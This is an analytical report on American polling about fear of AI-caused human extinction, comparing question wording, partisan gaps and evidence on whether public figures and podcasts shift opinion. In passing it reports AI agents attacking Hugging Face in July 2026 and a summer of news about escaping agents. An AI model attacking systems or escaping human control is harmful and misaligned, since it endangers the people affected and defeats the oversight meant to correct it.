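| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned (19% very) |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | The same | 43% concerned (16% very) |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Americans, by ideology | The same | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
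| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% say likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Americans, by party | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
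| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned (38% very) |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI, and importance of human control | 64% say too fast, and about 80% call human control highly important |

### "Concerned" and "likely"

The same person could easily count towards both Quinnipiac's 73% and the majority who didn't tell The Argument that extinction was likely. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, would presumably tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned. But if his estimate is close to 10%, he could honestly tell The Argument that extinction in that time isn't likely.

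This is because concern depends on both how likely people think an event is and how bad it would be. A mother may worry a lot about her toddler falling into the neighbour's pond while knowing that it probably won't happen. Even a small chance of extinction can justify a lot of concern, as with the plane that has a 10% chance of crashing. But someone who thinks extinction is likely may not feel very concerned if they also think it is centuries away or impossible to prevent.

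YouGov's question is ambiguous in another way. YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility" that AI will end the human race, and some may think they are being asked how bad that would be. Almost everyone who reads the question that way should answer "very".

YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each was, and the two rankings differed somewhat. 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion. The alien figure is a reason to be cautious about The Argument's 27%, because some people will call almost any catastrophe likely once a pollster has suggested it. However, "at least somewhat likely" is easier to agree with than "likely", so the share for aliens might have been lower in The Argument's poll.

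Quinnipiac's version is also easy to agree with. "Could" and "potentially" leave open the possibility that nothing will happen, and a threat to people's survival may not kill them. YouGov instead asked about AI ending the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about that in September 2026. Quinnipiac's poll was from the same month and also used the word "concerned", but the share of the whole population who were concerned in that poll was larger than the share of liberals in YouGov's.

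In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. A journalist could therefore accurately write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans see a danger, depending on which answers are counted. The 17% are more pessimistic than Geoffrey Hinton and most of the other researchers who have given a number. The question seems to have set no deadline, which makes a high answer more reasonable, but some of the 17% were probably expressing how much they dislike AI rather than estimating the risk.

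Headlines exaggerated the results by reporting perceived risk and concern as fear, though people can recognize a risk without being afraid of it. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams reported this as *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and two days later Landymore (2026) reported it as *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) likewise described everyone in Quinnipiac's 73% as afraid, although nearly half of them were only "somewhat concerned".

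### How much do dates and samples matter?

The Argument ran its poll before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Coxon resigned, so part of the gap could be a real rise in fear. But some broader attitudes hardly moved. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac the same. The share who think AI is moving too fast was also about the same in late September (64%) as in February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%. Neither question mentions extinction, so people may have become more afraid of that without changing their minds about daily life.

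YouGov's repeated question shows that fear of extinction from AI can fall as well as rise. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% of 1,989 adults that November. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The margin of error in June was about four points, so the smaller changes may be noise, but the ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 probably wasn't. In early 2026, 41% were concerned, but YouGov had asked about "a technology" ending the human race instead of AI. That question could cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so the result doesn't belong in the same series.

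The samples also differ. The Argument polled registered voters, while most of the others polled all adults. YouGov uses a panel that people choose to join, whereas NORC selects its panel at random. These differences don't seem to matter much for questions about the pace of AI, which pollsters word similarly. Pew found that 63% thought AI was moving too fast and AP-NORC found 64%, while a May poll reported by YouGov (2026) found 71%.

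The Pew and AP-NORC figures differ more than they appear to, because 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was moving too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. That ten-point gap is still much smaller than the 46-point gap between Quinnipiac and The Argument. Wording probably explains most of the larger gap. To check, a pollster could ask one random half of a sample how concerned they are and the other half, in the same week, how likely they think extinction is.

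### How many people both expect extinction and rank AI highly?

The Argument's poll also asked voters which two issues mattered most to them, and only 6% named AI. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 25% thought so without naming AI, which leaves about 2% who held that view and named AI.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say extinction is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
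| Don't say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI likely to cause extinction ranked it as a top issue (2% of all voters, out of 27%), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4% out of 73%). The belief therefore made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority. It may have made no difference at all, because the 2% is roughly 60 people and Jain gives whole percentages, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

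The table also shows that about two thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't say extinction was likely. They must have had other reasons, probably concerns about jobs and data centres.

The headline of Jain's article says that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care", which is an overstatement because a voter who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, would count as not caring. Jain thinks voters don't give AI a higher priority because the danger stays theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives. He thinks opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, because polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a top issue.

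Voters might also leave AI out of their top two because they think they can't do anything about it. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* and then said he could do nothing to control AI. Or many of the 27% may not really believe their answer. We might expect someone who sincerely thought everyone would die to mention it when asked about the country's problems.

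The autumn polls in the table don't repeat this ranking, so they can't show whether the resignation and the weeks of coverage made AI a priority. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also gave high ratings to protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Because AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, the poll doesn't show which one they would put first.

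### More afraid of people than of machines

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. More people chose misuse even though the news that summer had been full of escaping agents. CBS's finding that most people worry about AI acting on its own is consistent with this, since people can worry about both and be more concerned about one.

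This result seems to favour critics such as Jonathan Cook and Mark Tomlinson, who say people should fear the owners of AI, but "humans" could equally mean hackers, terrorists or foreign governments. Ted Cruz and Eric Schmidt also emphasise misuse, and neither wants to take power away from American AI companies because of it. The 52% presumably includes people who agree with Cook and people who agree with Schmidt, and the poll doesn't show how many hold each view.

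Polling about the AI companies themselves supports the populists more clearly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both say very similar things. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so most people don't see them as purely villainous.

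Despite distrust of the companies' leaders, about half of respondents in Politico's poll said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing. David Sacks and others who call the alarm a sales pitch or a plot therefore seem to be in the minority. But a sincere warning may not be persuasive. When Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, cited warnings from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, liberals found the argument fairly convincing but conservatives didn't.

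In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers got about as much support as keeping AI under human control. Theusch said his biggest concern about AI was job losses, including his own, ahead of anything in *The Terminator*. Jon Stewart also put job losses first when he covered AI in 2024.

Amy Kremer, whose group campaigns for human control of AI, could also cite the AP-NORC poll. But "human control" is vague, which makes it easier to get 80% of the country to agree. It could mean that people must be able to switch off a superintelligence, that a human should make the final decision about a loan, or that Congress should control AI instead of Silicon Valley.

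Donald Trump's views fit the polls less well. He called the danger a hoax, and the closest match in the polls is the 25% who told Quinnipiac they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. His stronger argument, about competing with China, also did poorly. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults called that goal highly important, the lowest share for any goal they list, and that 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. Only 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, while 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Similar distrust led Joe Rogan to wish for an AI president.

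### Should companies slow down or stop?

A large majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but support for stopping depends on the other options a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico didn't offer slowing down as an option, so many people who wanted that probably chose the pause. Polls about AI in government show the same pattern.

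The most popular position is therefore close to that of Dario Amodei, who wants slower development but not a halt, even though few people trust AI company leaders. The 30% who want to stop are closer to Bill Maher, who wanted to shut everything down until somebody understood it. Quinnipiac's option would stop development only until the systems passed an evaluation, while Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The 64% figure in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence, combines support for these two positions.

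People can want rules on AI without fearing extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival. In its message tests, Engagious found that people supported six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a politician who wants such rules may not need to convince voters of the takeover argument first.

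### Liberals and conservatives

In YouGov's 2023 polling, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending the human race, by 45% to 42%. By September 2026, concern had risen 19 points among liberals, to 61%. Among conservatives it was 44%, a one-point change that is well within the margin of error.

Conservatives may have become less worried and then more worried again, since the total for all adults dropped by about ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. And 44% is still a large share. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. On the second of that poll's three days, Trump posted that such fears were a hoax.

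The gap between left and right depends on the question. It was 10 points between the two candidates' voters in Politico's poll, 17 between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's, and 24 between Democrats and Republicans when YouGov asked whether AI's risks were "very serious". These pairs don't match exactly, since some Republicans are moderates and some conservatives didn't vote. But people on the right may also be more willing to say that a danger exists than to call it very serious.

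Democrats and Republicans also seem to have diverged on the pace of AI. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. The two results come from different pollsters, so a repeat by either one would be more convincing.

The divide probably began before September. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Total confidence barely changed, so the national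 average alone would not show these opposite shifts. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

Not every survey finds a political divide. Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on people's overall concern about AI, and its whole statistical model explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. But its measure of concern combined 16 worries, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so liberals and conservatives could differ sharply about extinction and still have similar totals.

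Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce fear of it. In YouGov's survey of nine threats, 63% of people who used AI tools often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the average. Self-reported knowledge may be inaccurate, and frequent users may differ from other people in age or in how much AI news they read. Still, these results count against the idea that people fear AI mainly because they have never tried it.

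The evidence on age is mixed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports growing concern among young adults, particularly about jobs, and AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But in YouGov's May poll, 28% of adults under 45 said AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

### Outside the United States

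There is little comparable evidence from other countries. On 10 September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether this was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question is closer to asking about likelihood than about concern, but people can consider a prospect realistic without thinking it likely. The answers therefore can't be compared directly with either YouGov's American trend or The Argument's 27%.

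Worry about AI has been growing in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the same week of warnings. The American political divide also has a faint parallel in Britain, where Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of uses of AI. But their study was about everyday applications, and someone can welcome AI in a hospital while fearing what a superintelligence might do.

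## Do public figures change opinion about AI takeover, or follow it?

Public figures can probably change what some of their followers think about AI takeover, but only modestly. Party politics seems to explain the largest shift in the polls, the growing worry among American liberals, better than anyone's warnings do. This answer is tentative because no published study seems to have tested whether a named entertainer changes opinion about takeover, and most of the evidence comes from research on other subjects or from experiments with written messages.

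### Three accounts of the same pattern

Suppose a podcaster warns about AI, and a month later his listeners are more worried than other people. There are several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The podcaster may have persuaded his listeners. They may have been worried already, and he chose the subject because he knew it would interest them. Or he and his listeners may both have reacted to the same news, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

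| Account | Timing | Party differences | Differences between audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures persuade their audiences | Opinion shifts after a figure speaks | Each side moves towards the figures it trusts | Followers change more than similar people who don't follow the figure |
| Figures voice what audiences already think | Opinion shifts first | Figures on each side repeat what their own supporters believe | Followers already differ from other people before the figure speaks |
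| Events move both | Figures and public shift soon after an event | Small, unless the two sides interpret the event differently | Followers and other people change by similar amounts |

More than one account can be true, since an event may give a host something to discuss, and his audience may hear about the event only from him.

Some of the timing is evidence against the view that public figures change opinion about AI takeover. YouGov recorded a rise in concern about extinction between March and June 2025, before Joe Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and before Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the call for a ban. These three events can't have caused the rise, though earlier warnings may have contributed to it and part of it could be noise.

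Public figures also sometimes follow their audiences. Drew Spartz put "murder" in his video's title after viewers ignored "blackmail", and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania turned against data centres a few months after the public did. Campaign groups sponsor videos in the hope of persuading people, but view counts can't show whether viewers changed their minds.

### When do people adopt a leader's view?

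The political scientist John Zaller set out the main theory of elite cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people first have to receive a message, which is more likely if they pay attention to politics. They then accept it unless they can see that it conflicts with their values, which often requires a cue, such as knowing which party supports it. They answer poll questions from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first, which would help explain why the results of AI polls depend so much on wording.

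Zaller's model predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share their view, whatever their own politics. When leaders disagree, attentive liberals and conservatives should grow further apart in their views, while people who ignore politics hardly change. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support the war early on, but attentive liberals turned against it after liberal leaders did.

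Pollsters usually question different people in each survey, which makes it hard to tell whether public figures lead opinion or follow it. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Lenz found that voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. He found little sign that voters who liked the idea moved towards Bush as the campaign publicised it, which they should have done if they were choosing a candidate by his policy.

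People don't follow their leaders on everything. Lenz found that voters judge politicians on performance, especially on the economy. Zaller's model implies that one more message makes little difference to someone who already has many ideas about a subject. Cues from public figures should therefore matter more on an unfamiliar issue such as AI takeover than on electricity bills or lost jobs, which people can observe for themselves. But Lenz studied politicians, and fans may not be as loyal to a comedian's opinions as voters are to a politician's.

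Cues can also reduce support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments about a hypothetical free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties backed it. People supported it significantly less if they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. If opinion about AI works the same way, a conservative who hears that Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence may become less willing to support a ban.

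Leaders can also weaken a message by attacking its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. Reading it reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and the transcripts show that these participants argued back more. Donald Trump's talk of a "SICK conspiracy" and David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" could have a similar effect on warnings about AI, although most of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained in the experiment.

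### What a five-month experiment with online creators found

The best evidence on the influence of online personalities is a field experiment by Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators they didn't already follow. Some participants were recommended progressive creators who mostly discuss politics. Others were recommended creators who mostly cover subjects such as food or fashion but occasionally include a progressive message. Still others were recommended creators who avoid politics. A control group got no recommendations.

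To encourage some participants to keep watching the videos for months, the team gave them nine quizzes about the videos and offered $20 for each one they passed. The quizzes covered only non-political details, to avoid teaching the political content. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

Just before the election, people who had followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than those who had followed non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Part of the difference arose because people who followed the non-political creators became more conservative, perhaps because they spent more time on platforms where right-wing content was doing well. In January, followers of progressive creators were about 10 percentage points more likely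 than the control group to favour liberal causes over conservative ones when they donated money, so some of the effect lasted. However, the creators had no significant effect on whether people voted or protested.

Creators who mostly avoided politics had about as much effect as the political creators, even though only about 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Participants also rated them more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues cite Rogan as a host who might gain trust this way. If they are right, a podcaster's remark about AI, made between conversations about comedy and cage fighting, could be more persuasive than the same remark from a senator.

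The experiment didn't involve AI, though, and the content creators in it all leaned in one direction. Rogan has both called AI a monster and nominated it for president, so his influence may partly cancel out. Long-standing fans may also react differently from people who were paid to start watching. The team thinks its results probably understate the influence on long-standing fans, because they feel closer to the creator. But it also cites a study by Kim and York in which loyal followers of some Instagram influencers disengaged when those influencers suddenly became political.

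Influence is very hard to separate from selection without random assignment. PsyPost describes a study in which listening to one popular comedy podcast predicted a vote for Trump in 2024 better than anything except having voted for him in 2020. The researchers controlled for age, party, income and use of other media. But some people may have started listening because they were already warming to Trump, and those controls wouldn't reveal that.

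People don't always choose podcasts for their politics. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026), which covers 36,659 podcast episodes, argues that listeners sort themselves more by a taste for masculine or feminine content than by ideology. A host with such an audience could reach people who disagree with him, and might persuade some of them.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Several recent studies have tested warnings about AI itself. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compare people's answers before and after a warning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked people which messages would make them act. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that gave moment-by-moment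 reactions to a script.

| Study | Participants | What they read or heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | 97 Americans recruited online, 2026 | Extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms | A worse view of AI's effect on society and less trust in safety testing, but no clear change on loss of control |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a Harvard book event, March 2026 | A 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, then a conversation that included counterarguments | Average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
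| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | 18 short messages on six themes | Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst |
| Engagious | Liberal and conservative focus groups, July and August 2026 | Warnings from AI executives, replaced in the second round by an account of the Hugging Face attack | The executives fairly convinced only liberals, while the attack had a "sizable persuasive effect" |

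None of these studies reports a later follow-up, so they can't show whether any change lasted even a week.

In the study with the 97 readers, the strongest result is their more negative view of AI's effect on society, because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading. The fall in trust in safety testing is less certain. The researchers asked different questions about testing each time, in a fixed order, so the later questions may themselves have drawn more sceptical answers. The result on loss of control is hard to interpret because the researchers also used different statements each time.

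The study's other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, with or without humanlike language. The humanlike language made little or no difference to their views on loss of control. This is mild evidence that any effect of Bill Maher's warning doesn't depend on his calling AI programs "psychopaths". But the researchers' edits were much subtler, such as replacing "behave in ways" with "exhibit patterns".

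The Harvard result is smaller than it looks. The median estimate rose by 20 points, but attendees had to choose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range, and 61% didn't change their answer. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, and some attendees may have felt they ought to look persuaded. Still, estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who knew a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who knew a great deal. Zaller's model would predict this, because the well-informed already had many ideas about the subject.

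In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants repeatedly saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. This ranks the messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Several of the researchers work for campaign organisations. Messages about extinction came last overall, yet eleven months later Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could "kill us all" spread further than any earlier warning. Both results could be right, because a message can spread widely without making people sign a petition.

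In the Engagious focus groups, describing a real attack seemed to work better than citing famous names. This supports the idea that events matter, but most participants had never heard of the attack until the script described it. People have to hear about an event before it can change their minds, though the person who tells them may not need to be famous. The comparison is also imperfect because Engagious changed the script in other ways at the same time, such as adding a passage that admitted the risk sounded like science fiction. It published no sample size or scores.

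There is even less evidence about support for policies. At Harvard, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and ended at 96%. In a small pilot study by Wilson, people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But he asked people to report how their own views had changed, and many could have guessed what answer he hoped for. The much larger University of Zurich experiments, in which headlines about catastrophe also increased concern, are better evidence that warnings have an immediate effect.

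To isolate the effect of a messenger, researchers would have to give people the same words and vary only the name attached. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* comes close. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements differed in content, which may explain the voters' preference better than who made them.

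### Why did liberals become more worried than conservatives?

In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives. Trump's post calling AI takeover a hoax can't explain a gap that opened over three years, and telling conservatives not to worry doesn't explain why liberals became more worried. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reports that the parties barely differed in the summer of 2023, when 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats worried about an existential threat from AI. By late 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten humanity's future, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The questions differ, so these figures aren't a trend, but they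 suggest that a modest gap existed well before Trump's post.

Bannon, Beck and Hawley all warned about AI, but conservative concern was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, which counts against the simplest version of the persuasion account. A defender could say that Trump, Sacks and Andreessen were telling the same people the opposite, so some conservatives may have become more worried and others less, and the average would not show either change. A pollster could check this by comparing Bannon's regular listeners with other conservatives. Bannon's warnings were also mostly about jobs and powerful companies, so they may have made listeners dislike Silicon Valley without making them expect extinction.

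Persuasion might explain liberals' views better, since Sanders has warned about AI loudly and often. But the gap seems to have opened before his main Senate speech on the subject in February 2026.

A more promising explanation is that liberals came to distrust AI because of who was in power. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while Republicans' views had improved. In between, Trump returned to office and took the industry's side. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, say this supported industry lobbyists and undermined the people who had spent years pushing for state rules. (This Sanders is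 Nathan, not the senator.)

This explanation fits the timing and accounts for why liberals moved most. If it is right, liberal concern would fall and conservative concern would rise if a Democratic president embraced the AI companies. But it is hard to separate from elite cues, because a president's support for an industry is a cue, and his opponents may react against it as people in the trade experiments did. Unlike the hoax post, which was a single remark, this cue lasted for many months and consisted largely of government actions.

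If liberals simply disliked whatever Trump promoted, they should be more worried than conservatives about every aspect of AI. But Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were equally concerned about its everyday use, although they differed on regulation. Perhaps people judge AI in daily life by their own experience but rely more on cues when judging the risk of extinction, which nobody has experienced.

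Differences in media use could also matter, but there is little evidence for this. About a fifth of each party regularly gets news from influencers, according to Pew figures from August 2024 cited in EMARKETER's *The Rise of Political and News Creators*. The two sides may follow influencers who say different things about AI, but nobody seems to have measured how often each side hears about takeover, or in what tone. Conservative outlets have covered the subject. Coxon appeared on Fox News, and Will Cain devoted parts of at least two programmes to losing control of AI.

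Events alone don't explain the gap, because liberals and conservatives lived through the same ones. The two groups could have interpreted those events differently. For example, liberals could have seen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as proof that Trump's allies were reckless. That could have widened the gap but not started it, because the gap had begun to open before the attack.

### A study that could decide the matter

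Researchers could test the three accounts with a panel survey of podcast listeners. They would recruit several thousand people and record which shows they usually hear, how worried they are about AI takeover, how likely they think it is, and which policies they support. The survey should also cover many other subjects so that participants don't guess its purpose. When a host next devoted an episode to takeover, the researchers would repeat the questions one week and three months later.

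To estimate how much a show's episode on AI takeover changed its listeners' level of worry, researchers would match each listener with someone of the same age, sex, party and initial level of worry who listens to a similar show that hadn't covered AI. The estimated effect is the change among listeners minus the change in the comparison group. For example, if worry rose by 8 points among listeners and 5 points among the others, the researchers would attribute 3 points to the episode and the other 5 to the news. If worry changed equally in both groups, events would be the better explanation. To find out whether the host follows his audience, the researchers would have to survey listeners for a year or more and check whether their worry tends to rise before he raises the subject.

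To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or fewer if people's first answers predict their later ones well. They would also do better to study an interview that didn't coincide with other major AI news. Rogan's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo would have been a poor choice because it came out on the day Coxon resigned, and listeners heard about both. Rogan's July 2025 interview with Yampolskiy would have been better because there was no AI story of that size in the news at the time.

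The main source of bias would be self-selection. People who choose to play a three-hour episode about AI may already be growing more worried, and matching can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. Researchers could reduce this bias by counting every regular listener as exposed, including those who skipped the episode, though this would make the effect look smaller. A better solution is to choose people at random and pay them to listen, as Chmel and colleagues did with their quizzes. That would remove most of the bias, but people who are paid to listen may react differently from fans.
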